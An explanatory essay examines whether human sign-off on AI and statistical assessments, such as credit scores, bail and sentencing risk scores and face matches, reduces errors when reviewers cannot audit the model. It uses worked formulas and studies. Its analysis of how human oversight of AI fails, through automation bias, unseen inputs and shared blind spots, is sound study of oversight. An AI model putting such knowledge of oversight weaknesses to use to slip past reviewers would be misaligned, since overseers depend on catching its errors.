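# Human sign-off on AI assessments that the reviewer cannot audit: does it improve outcomes?

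## What does a reviewer sign for when the model cannot be inspected?

Human sign-off on an AI assessment means that a person formally approves a model's judgement about a case before that judgement takes effect. The assessment can be a score, grade, rating, recommendation or written report. Lenders use sign-off in credit decisions, hospitals in diagnosis, employers in recruitment and welfare offices in benefits decisions. The reviewer may accept the assessment or override it by changing or rejecting it. If the reviewer would have signed whatever the assessment was, the approval is usually called rubber-stamping.

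Reviewers often cannot check how a model reached its result. A model is unauditable for a reviewer if secrecy, complexity, lack of access or lack of time prevents them from inspecting its workings, its inputs or its record of past errors. Someone else may still be able to audit it. For example, an engineer at the vendor may be able to trace how the model produced a score when nobody at the bank can. It is disputed whether approval under these conditions improves outcomes. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, reserves the word "meaningful" for oversight that improves the quality of decisions, and warns that simply including a person is unlikely to prevent harmful ones.

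### One application, from form to signature

Underwriting is how a lender decides whether an applicant is creditworthy and should receive a loan, according to the FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024). It is part of a manual for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises US banks. Another chapter, the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), whose text goes back to March 2007, explains how statisticians develop credit scores. They normally sample at least 1,000 old accounts that went well, at least 1,000 that went badly, and about 750 rejected applicants. They look for characteristics that separate good accounts from bad ones, such as past payments, present debts or years with the same employer, and assign points to each possible answer. A new applicant's score is the sum of her points.

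Suppose a woman applies for a credit card at a bank that buys its credit scores from a vendor. The classic FICO scale, the best known in the United States, runs from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower risk of serious delinquency over the next 24 months. The bank lends at or above a cut-off, say 680, and sends applications near it to a loan officer. The officer receives the woman's application with a score of 672 and a recommendation to decline.

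The officer has the application form, the credit report, the score and the cut-off in front of him. He does not have the points that make up the score, the accounts from which the vendor built the model, or the repayment record of earlier applicants who scored 672. He also does not know how the model handles missing data. The FDIC notes that some lenders have not reported their customers' credit limits to the credit bureaus, and a scoring model may then use the highest balance ever drawn in place of the missing limit. Suppose the applicant has another card with a limit of $10,000, owes $1,800 on it and has never owed more than $2,000. She is using 18% of her credit, but if the limit is missing, a model that substitutes the highest balance will calculate 90%. The officer might notice a blank field in the report, but only someone who knew the substitution rule could tell how it had affected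 the score.

Once the reviewer signs, the file holds a score, a decision, a name and a date, perhaps with a reason code. This record is good evidence that a person with authority let the refusal go out, but no evidence that he read the credit report, that the inputs were right, or that an applicant with a score of 672 deserved to be refused. The bank will not learn later whether the refusal was right, because someone who never got the card can neither repay nor default on it. Modellers instead make assumptions about how rejected applicants would have behaved, because lending to them just to improve the model would cost too much.

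### Approving, judging again, auditing

People use the word "review" for at least three different activities. In *output approval*, the reviewer sees one assessment and decides whether to let it stand, as the loan officer did. In *independent judgement*, which auditors call re-performance, the reviewer works through the same case from the evidence, without relying on the model's result, and then compares the two results. A *system audit* measures how often the model is wrong across many cases, in which direction and for whom.

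An FDIC example shows why approving individual applications cannot replace an audit. A credit bureau's chart predicts that 1 borrower in 20 at a certain score will turn out bad, but the bank finds that 5 in 20 do, so the model badly underestimates the risk of this bank's customers at that score. An officer who approved those 20 applications one by one would have seen nothing wrong, because the error appears only in the aggregate. Even the first default would not have alarmed him, since the chart predicted one. Judging each file independently would not have been certain to expose the error either, though repeated disagreements with the model might have raised suspicion.

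An audit can also go ahead where inspection is impossible. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank supervisors, says that a vendor may not hand over its code, data or methodology, but still advises banks to validate the product and compare its outputs with what later happened. (The guidance is not binding, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and does not cover generative or agentic AI.) It also asks for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get it changed. A loan officer reviewing individual files rarely meets any of these conditions. So a bank may know a model fairly well from its results while the employee who signs off cannot inspect it, and the bank may not pass that knowledge on to him.

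In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly separate real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one machine-written report, from systemic oversight, such as a developer watching for declining accuracy over many scans. They add a compliance layer that enforces rules and contracts. One person may hold several of these roles. For example, the radiologist can also report a pattern of errors to the developer. When the researchers applied their scheme to a hiring process, they identified two formally appointed overseers between whom responsibility could easily be lost.

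### How a model comes to be closed

Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine Thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the character and scale of machine learning. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list trade secrets law, confidential training data, the structure of neural networks, and complexity. A reviewer who must sign off on a case can also face three other obstacles: inputs that the screen does not show, questions with no known right answer, and lack of time. What the reviewer can still use depends on which of these obstacles they face.

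When a vendor keeps its formula secret, the reviewer can still see the case file and, eventually, the outcomes. Vendors who refuse to share their formulas usually supply validation reports by outside parties. The FDIC accepts such a report only if it gives enough information to judge the scope of the work and the vendor's response to the findings. It also tells examiners to scrutinize banks that trust a product merely because the rest of the industry does. In principle, a better contract could give the reviewer access to the formula.

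Crootof and colleagues point out that even the designers of some deep learning models cannot explain how the system reaches a conclusion. A contract that gave the loan officer access to the code of such a model would therefore not help him. An institution can still run a second model on the same cases and investigate where the results differ. A difference does not show that the first model is wrong, since the error may be in the second.

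If the screen doesn't show the inputs, the reviewer can only judge whether the score looks plausible. He will query a score of 350 for someone who has never missed a payment, but a 672 that should have been 710 looks like any other score. This check therefore works best on large errors and does little to protect the applicant with the missing credit limit.

Some assessments have no right answer that anyone can look up. A loan assessment can be checked against the loan's outcome, though only two years later and only if the bank made the loan. An essay grade has no such outcome, so the reviewer can check it only against their own knowledge and the opinion of other qualified people. This can establish that they disagree with the model but not, strictly, that the model is wrong.

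Lack of time can keep a reviewer from inspecting a model even if nothing else prevents it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that time pressure and productivity targets move officials from scrutiny to routine acceptance, and that this is a rational adjustment when the drawbacks of questioning the system outweigh the apparent benefits. His article is a policy commentary based largely on his own research, so it is better read as an explanation of the problem than as a measurement of it. A reviewer with ninety seconds can do little more than compare a number with a cut-off. Unlike the other obstacles, this is one the employer creates and could remove.

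According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers can monitor a system successfully only if the relevant information is available and they notice it and interpret it correctly. Whether they have the authority, skill and a practicable way to intervene matters only after those conditions are met. When a model cannot be audited, monitoring fails early because reviewers lack the relevant information. Training and motivation can help them notice and interpret cues, but cannot supply missing ones.

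### What the signature is for

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why lawmakers might want a person in an automated process, among them slowing it down, respecting the dignity of those affected and preserving jobs. Advocates of sign-off usually give three: a person catches errors, adds facts that the model lacks and bears responsibility.

A human reviewer's most familiar role is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud, for a time without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer took part. Crootof and colleagues present this as a warning against leaving people out, and it is one. But the two groups of cases may not be comparable, so the gap between the error rates does not measure what the reviewers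 contributed. The 44% error rate also shows that many wrong accusations still got through when a reviewer was involved.

Adding facts is a different task, because the model may have handled the data it had correctly. A system that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that a blood transfusion is available. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can correct the estimate. She needs to know that the model makes this assumption, but she doesn't need to understand its mathematics. A reviewer of a closed model may not know what it assumes or which facts it already includes, so she may count the same fact twice. For example, a loan officer who raises an applicant's rating because the applicant has a steady job may be adding points that the score already contains.

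Bank supervisors are wary of overrides partly for this kind of reason. An override draws on information that the scoring system does not consider, and the FDIC wants banks to use overrides with considerable caution where the score predicts losses well. It says that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off at all. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* gives more weight to the benefits of overrides, which can widen access to credit, but it also records the worry that subjective second reviews undermine the score's objectivity. It treats frequent overrides as a sign of a mismatch between the score and the lender's own policy.

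A reviewer can be responsible for a decision only if they could have decided otherwise. Crootof and colleagues think a reviewer can fairly answer for the final decision if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it. They use two terms from earlier work on automation to describe a reviewer who lacks these. A "liability sponge" takes the blame, and a "moral crumple zone" takes it in a way that protects the system and the people who designed, bought or deployed it. Formal authority to override the system may not be enough. The EDPS observes that operators hold back from overriding because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right.

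Success at one of these purposes is weak evidence of success at the others. A bank may be able to name the officer responsible for every loan it has made in ten years, even if those officers never corrected a single score. A physician may be very good at supplying the missing fact about transfusions and still never notice that the model has read another patient's blood test. Public confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. Researchers on oversight warn in *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, that patients may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor has approved it, even if the approval made it no more accurate. Each purpose therefore needs its own test. Error-catching can be measured by the share of wrong assessments that reviewers correct, and the value of added facts by how the overridden cases turned out. The test for responsibility is whether the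 person named could have changed the result. What laws and courts require of a review is a separate question.

### Person alone, model alone, model plus reviewer

Testing whether sign-off improves decisions requires comparing three ways of handling the same cases: people decide without the model, the model's assessments take effect unreviewed, or a reviewer sees each assessment and approves or overrides it. Comparing the model plus reviewer with people alone shows whether introducing the model helped, but only a comparison with the model alone shows whether the review helped. A hospital that introduces a good model together with a useless review will see its results improve, and may well credit the improvement to the doctors who sign off.

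In an invented example from the In-Mind article, an AI tool named DocBot diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, and doctors on their own 80%. If each question has only two possible answers and the doctors' mistakes are independent of DocBot's, the two disagree in 26% of cases. When doctors review DocBot's answers, the final diagnosis is correct in 90% of cases if they always defer to it and 80% if they never do. Picking the right side in every disagreement would yield 98%, and picking the wrong side every time 72%. The result within that range depends on whether the doctors can tell which of DocBot's answers to distrust, an ability that skill at diagnosis does not guarantee and that a closed model makes hard to learn.

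Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" only when person and model together do better than either alone, and treat it as more demanding than detecting errors or taking over when the system fails. Three rates determine whether review removes more errors than it adds. The model error rate (*p*) is the share of assessments that are wrong before review, the detection rate (*d*) is the share of wrong assessments that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate (*f*) is the share of correct assessments that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

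### Too much trust and too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, as when a loan officer sees "decline" and does not open the credit report. The EDPS argues that if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, whoever signs it. It cites the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions that are strongly influenced by a system's recommendations.

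*Anchoring* is the influence of a number or verdict someone has already seen on their later judgement. It can affect even a reviewer who checks. The officer sees the score of 672, reads the whole file carefully and settles on "slightly below the line". Without the score, he might have called the applicant a good risk. He would probably describe his conclusion as his own opinion.

The opposite failing is *algorithm aversion*, the researchers' term for giving a model's output less weight than its record deserves. A reviewer who does this may look more conscientious than one who defers to the model, because he overrides it often and writes down his reasons, but he also turns correct assessments into wrong ones. The right amount of trust depends on how often the model errs and in what kinds of cases, so a reviewer who has never seen the error record has to guess.

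## When does a second look reduce errors, and when does it add them?

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to lend, and one of the two answers is right. An override then either corrects a mistake or creates one. If the model error rate is *p*, the reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong assessments, which leaves *p*(1 − *d*), and spoils a share *f* of the right ones, which adds (1 − *p*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore

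*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

This is lower than *p* only if *dp* is greater than *f*(1 − *p*), that is, if the reviewer corrects more assessments than he spoils. The two sides are equal when *p* = *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is the break-even model error rate. Review reduces errors if the model is wrong more often than this, and adds them if it is wrong less often.

Some models of human review leave out *f*, so in them checking the AI's output can never make it worse. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026), which studies how to pay people for checking AI output, puts accuracy after review at 1 − *p*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance that the worker catches an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) makes the same simplification. It suits both papers because they study how much effort a worker will choose to spend. The second paper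 also separates noticing an error from fixing it. In its model, a worker who notices 60% of errors and correctly redoes 75% of those has a *d* of only 45%. On a yes-or-no question, noticing the error is enough, since there is only one other answer.

### The same reviewer, a better model

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the wrong assessments (*d* = 50%) and wrongly changes 2% of the right ones (*f* = 2%). These numbers are invented, as are those in the other worked examples below. His break-even point is 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8%. The table shows the effect of his review on 1,000 cases from models of different quality.

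| Model error rate | Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| 3.8% | 38 | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows. With the 1% model, he has only ten errors to find and 990 right answers to spoil, so even a small *f* adds more errors than he corrects. Psychologists face the same problem when testing for rare conditions. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a test is useful only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. Bank supervisors' caution about overriding scores that predict losses well follows the same logic.

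*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that revise answers. If 75% of the original answers are right, the share of wrong answers corrected must be more than three times the share of right answers spoiled for revision to raise accuracy. At 95% it must be more than 19 times, so a reviser who spoils more than 1 in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one. In one experiment, the model Llama 3.2 answered 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again with a worked solution from another model, Mistral. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral corrected 263 of 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. Human reviewers' rates can't be inferred from these results,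 but the same calculation applies to them.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, measured something close to *d* and *f* in people. They showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of passport-style photographs. Each volunteer saw nine pairs of different people whom a commercial face recognition algorithm would have matched by mistake, and three genuine pairs. The volunteers rejected about 91% of the false matches at the loosest security setting and 79% at the strictest. They also accepted only 67% of the genuine matches, so *f* was 33%. With *d* at 79% and *f* at 33%, reviewing the algorithm's matches would reduce errors only if more than about 29% of them were false.

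The break-even point is probably lower in real use. The researchers picked the hardest pairs of both kinds, and because most pairs showed different people, the volunteers may have leaned towards answering "different". They also didn't see the algorithm's verdict, and seeing it in practice might make reviewers accept more of its mistakes.

The experiment also shows that *d* can fall as the model improves, because a strict setting removes the easy mistakes and leaves the lookalikes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) offers a similar hypothesis about language models that check their own work: stronger models make fewer errors, but these are harder to correct because a larger share lie in how the model sets up the problem and a smaller share in the arithmetic. In the invented example, if the model's error rate falls from 10% to 5% and *d* falls from 50% to 30%, break-even rises to about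 6% and review increases the errors from 50 to 54.

Telling the reviewer to be more suspicious does not necessarily help. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory measures separately how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how much doubt they need before they act. A reviewer who acts on less doubt raises both *d* and *f*. Under the theory's standard assumptions, the reviewer in the example could raise *d* from 50% to 78% without getting better at telling the cases apart, but *f* would rise from 2% to 10%. With the 10% model, he would then leave 112 errors, more than if he had done nothing.

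### Errors in data the reviewer never sees

So far the reviewer has had some chance of catching any error. Suppose instead that 60 of the 100 errors lie in data he never sees, such as the missing credit limit of the woman who applied for a card. He catches 80% of the other 40, a much higher rate than before, but this corrects only 32 errors. The remaining 68, plus the 18 correct assessments he wrongly changes, make 86 errors. Even if he caught all 40 visible errors, 78 would remain. More training or care cannot bring the number below that unless he also wrongly changes fewer correct assessments.

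*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar limit in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, although there the model looks for errors and people correct them. The simulation assumes that the model cannot detect some types of payment error. When people reviewed only the cases that the model flagged, raising its detection rate for the other types from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions that met the study's target from 17 to 21. Adding ordinary reviews of unflagged cases gave a second source of evidence and helped more than perfect detection did. With those reviews, 25 jurisdictions met the target even at 60% detection.

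### Reviewers who make the same mistakes as the model

A reviewer who has all the data can still make the same mistakes as the model. Suppose the model and a reviewer working alone are each wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in about 10 cases and they disagree in 180. If they tend to get the same cases wrong, they might both be wrong in 60 and disagree in only 80. When both are wrong, they give the same answer, so nothing prompts anyone to look again.

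Now suppose the reviewer rechecks the evidence whenever they disagree with the AI, and settles 70% of the disagreements correctly. If the mistakes are independent, 64 errors remain, of which nobody noticed 10 and the reviewer settled 54 wrongly. With the shared blind spot, 84 remain. As with the doctors and DocBot, the gain depends on picking the right side. If the reviewer tossed a coin to settle each disagreement, about 100 errors would remain in either case.

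The four face recognition algorithms that Edakoth and colleagues tested were about equally accurate, but reviewers accepted false matches from one nearly twice as often as from another. The researchers suggest that some algorithms may rely more than others on the facial features people use. They recommend that buyers consider both how many mistakes an algorithm makes and how easily people can catch them. A bank choosing between two equally accurate credit models could likewise compare how easily its reviewers catch each model's mistakes.

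### Why override and agreement rates are poor measures

Organisations can easily count overrides, and the ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, asks them to keep a log. But the count doesn't show whether a reviewer is reducing errors. With the 10% model, the reviewer in the example overrides 68 of 1,000 assessments, 50 rightly and 18 wrongly, which cuts the number of errors from 100 to 68. (The overrides and remaining errors are equal only because *d* is 50%, so he misses as many errors as he corrects.) Someone who overrode 68 assessments at random would correct about 7 and spoil about 61, raising the number of errors to about 154.

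The log also omits the errors that the reviewer missed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that if *V* assessments have an error rate of *p* and the reviewer detects a fraction *d* of the errors, then *Vp* assessments are wrong but the institution observes only *Vpd* errors. If a growing workload cut the reviewer's detection rate from 50% to 25%, he would correct 25 of every 100 errors instead of 50. His manager might conclude from the shorter log that the model had improved.

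A reviewer who never overrides a model may still be reviewing carefully. A model that errs in 1% of cases has a 61% chance of making no mistakes in 50 of them, and a careful reviewer may also find nothing to override if the errors lie in data he cannot see. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". The paper also suggests comparing the override rate with the model's measured error rate and testing reviewers with seeded errors, which are known mistakes deliberately placed among the cases. Seeded errors are a better basis for judging reviewers because the tester knows which assessments are wrong.

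High agreement does not prove rubber-stamping either. If a model and a person are each right 99% of the time and make independent mistakes, they will agree in about 98% of cases without seeing each other's answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns that cases where a person's first decision already matched the AI's advice cannot show whether the person relied on it. The experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) use only cases where the first decision and the advice differed, and measure how often people switched to the AI's answer, adopted wrong advice, and rejected right advice. As Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarizes the regulator's view, the warning sign is reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and also cannot show that they assessed the cases.

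Comparing total errors before and after review is better because it shows whether review helped, but it does not reveal *d* and *f*. Reitich re-examines a published test in which GPT-4 revised its own answers to 200 mathematics problems and went from 191 right to 183. GPT-4 may have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17. The remedy would be to help the model find errors in the first case and to keep it from changing right answers in the second. Telling the two apart requires a record of each case before and after review, along with the right answer.

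### When some errors cost more than others

The break-even formula gives every error the same weight. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm both less likely and less severe, so severity matters too. Let *C* be the harm from an error that the reviewer could correct and *H* the harm from one that the reviewer introduces. Review then reduces total harm only if *dpC* is greater than *f*(1 − *p*)*H*, and the break-even error rate becomes *fH*/(*dC* + *fH*).

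For a bank, *C* and *H* swap values depending on whether the model recommends "decline" or "lend". Suppose a bad loan costs five times as much as turning away a good customer. When the model recommends "decline", a correct override wins back a good customer, but a mistaken one makes a bad loan. With *d* at 50% and *f* at 2% as before, the break-even error rate is about 17%. If 10% of 1,000 "decline" recommendations are wrong, review reduces the errors from 100 to 68 but still loses the bank money, because 18 new bad loans cost more than 50 recovered customers are worth. When the model recommends "lend", the break-even error rate is only about 0.8%. Reviewing 1,000 of these recommendations is therefore worthwhile even if just 1% are wrong, although the number of errors rises from 10 to 25. The bank might sensibly review only the "lend" recommendations, but good applicants whom the model refuses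 would then lose their second chance, and the bank chooses whether to include the cost to them in *C*.

Reviewing also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who needs five minutes on average to find an error that is there and ten to repair it, while an error that escapes takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Lijo assumes that repairs never introduce new errors, so the threshold would be higher if reviewers sometimes overrode correct drafts. To claim with 95% confidence that a model's error rate was below 0.85%, someone would first have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

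### Graded scores, learning and deterrence

With graded scores, an override can improve an assessment without making it right. If a score of 672 should have been 710, a reviewer who raises it to 700 removes most of the error. Counting how many scores improved can also mislead. A reviewer who moves ten scores 5 points closer to the truth and one score 80 points away from it improves ten assessments and worsens one, but increases the total error by 30 points. It is fairer to compare how far the scores are from the truth before and after review, perhaps with extra weight on those that cross the cut-off.

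The rates *d* and *f* are also averages over a particular mix of cases. Reitich found that estimates pooled over easy and hard arithmetic problems could predict results poorly when the mix changed, and that separate estimates for each level of difficulty did better on average. A reviewer may reduce errors on hard files but add them on easy ones, which is the reason to send only some cases to a person.

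The formula also leaves out anything that happens after the case is closed. Using the reviewer's corrections to improve the model may prevent errors in thousands of later cases. In the example, though, the developer would receive 18 mistaken overrides along with the 50 good ones, and would learn nothing about the 50 errors that the reviewer missed.

The formula takes the model's error rate as given, but review may change it. A vendor who expects experts to examine its assessments may test the model more carefully before selling it. If this reduced the error rate from 10% to 6%, 49 errors in 1,000 would remain after review instead of 68, and much of the benefit would come from errors the model no longer made. But a vendor may also test less if it expects reviewers to catch the mistakes. If the error rate then rose to 15%, 92 errors would remain after review, only slightly fewer than the 100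 that the original model would have made without review.

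## Do people who can override a score improve on it?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of this evidence concerns something close to sign-off.

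Because the experiments measured success in different ways, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances divided by their standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). By the usual conventions, the gain is medium to large and the loss is small.

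People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI to begin with (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). A bank that buys a model because it outperforms the bank's staff is in the second situation, which will apply to more tasks as models improve.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate both outcomes with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. People who saw the AI's answer were right 69% of the time, four percentage points below the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer were right 90% of the time, 17 points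 above the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI, although they did not test this.

The pooled figures are a poor guide to any single workplace because results varied greatly between experiments and the participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. Tasks in which people chose between fixed options showed a loss (*g* = −0.27), while tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain (*g* = 0.19). The gain was based on so few results that it could be due to chance.

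### The option to adjust

People may want the power to override a model even if they use it badly. Sele and Chugunova describe a relevant experiment in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH, a Swiss technical university, used short personal profiles to predict how other people had done in a mathematics test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers made the two estimates almost identical and told the students that both sources performed equally well, with an average error of 15 to 20 percentiles.

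The students preferred the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate as it stood. When they could adjust the estimate, that share rose by 7 percentage points, and they reported being more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate.

These students were less likely to adjust an estimate when its error was large than when it was small, and when they did adjust an estimate with a large error, they tended to change it less. This matters because a reviewer who makes some clumsy changes might still be worth having if she stops the worst mistakes. A badly wrong estimate can look plausible, as when it predicts that someone with a good student's profile did well on a test he failed.

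Sele and Chugunova expect the result to depend on the model's reliability, the reviewer's expertise and whether the reviewer can examine the inputs. Students who guess at strangers' test results have little expertise to contribute, while judges have far more experience and usually know more about the case.

### Risk scores at sentencing

Many American courts give judges a score that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, but let them decide what to do with it. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied Virginia, where courts began using such scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent felonies, a low score led to a recommendation to keep the offender out of jail or prison.

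To find out whether the score influenced judges, the researchers compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off, who were nearly alike except for the recommendation. Those who just qualified for a recommendation of diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score did influence judges, but they still imprisoned more than half of the people recommended for diversion.

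Stevenson and Doleac then examined the effect on crime by comparing offenders covered by the new policy with offenders it did not cover, before and after the courts adopted the scores. Judges imprisoned about as many nonviolent offenders as before, but shifted prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had improved the judges' predictions. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

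Part of the explanation is how judges treat young defendants. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young people get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the scores were introduced, the chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. The researchers estimate that it would have risen by 15 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

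Many of these overrides would count as mistakes if they were scored as predictions. A judge may know that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves a shorter sentence. In a later version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that strict adherence to the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. Whether the judges' discretion improved sentencing therefore depends partly on how much weight youth should get, which data on reoffending cannot settle.

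The scores were also weak predictors. Even under ideal conditions, the researchers' own models explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Such scores can still sort people into higher- and lower-risk groups, but they predict individual outcomes poorly. It is unclear how much they added to what judges already knew.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Comparing outcomes before and after a policy can pick up other changes that happened at the same time. A randomised trial avoids this. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond or require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines these ratings with other information, such as how much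 risk the county will tolerate, and recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge demanded cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone on a signature and that person then missed court or offended.

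Seeing the recommendation changed the judge's decisions little. They matched it in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 75% when the judge had. The judge demanded cash bail in roughly a quarter of cases either way, and the share of wrong decisions did not change significantly. The researchers also found no sign that seeing the recommendations made the judge better at overriding the wrong ones.

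The formula alone did not decide any defendant's case in the trial, so the researchers had to work out how it would have performed. They could not observe how a person who had to post cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature, just as a bank cannot observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. They could calculate only the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even so, it was clear that the formula alone would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

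In Dane County, the judge's overrides improved on the score's recommendations, but having the score did not improve the judge's decisions. The formula did poorly partly because of its cut-off for cash bail, which it recommended in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Only about 5% of cases led to a new violent crime, so by that measure, recommending bail for more than a third of defendants will often be unnecessary, however well the formula ranks them. A more lenient cut-off might have narrowed the gap between the formula and the judge.

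The comparison also depends on the weight given to each error. For missed court dates, the data clearly favour the judge over the formula only if one unnecessary demand for cash bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who fails to appear. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data and present their results as an illustration of the method, so the trial's final results could differ.

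### Sixty-two bail judges

To separate a judge's skill from her leniency, researchers have to compare her with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) makes this comparison for 62 judges and 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on two separate risks, missing court and being arrested again. A 6 for new arrests led to a recommendation to detain.

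The judges overrode about 18% of the recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have detained, and detained 12% of those whom it would have released. Because the algorithm recommended release in about 84% of cases, overrides to detain slightly outnumbered overrides to release.

Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants. The researchers compared the share of those released who missed court or were arrested again with the share expected if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order gets the same result as the algorithm, so she does better or worse only if she releases different people.

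Here too, nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers used the court's shift system, which assigns cases to judges almost at random. Lenient judges release nearly all defendants with a given score, so their results indicate how the people detained by stricter judges would have behaved. Without this comparison, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm. Several other estimation methods gave similar results, as did separate analyses of missed court dates and new arrests.

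On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among people released by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better if they had chosen their overrides by tossing a coin.

Secrecy cannot explain these results, because the city had trained its judges in how the scoring worked and the report on each defendant listed all the factors behind the scores. Judges could also calculate the more detailed score themselves. They could see far more of how this algorithm worked than the loan officer could see of the credit score, yet most of them still could not improve on it. Letting people see how a model works may be necessary for catching some kinds of error, but it does not by itself make them good at overriding the model.

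The findings from Dane County and this city differ less than they seem to. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a formula at its own cut-off, which was rather strict. Angelova and colleagues moved the cut-off to match each judge, so their algorithm could not do worse by being too harsh. The city had also developed its tool from local defendants' records.

### What the better judges knew

The judges who beat the algorithm were hard to identify in advance. They resembled the others in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, and they overrode the algorithm about as often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The one notable difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

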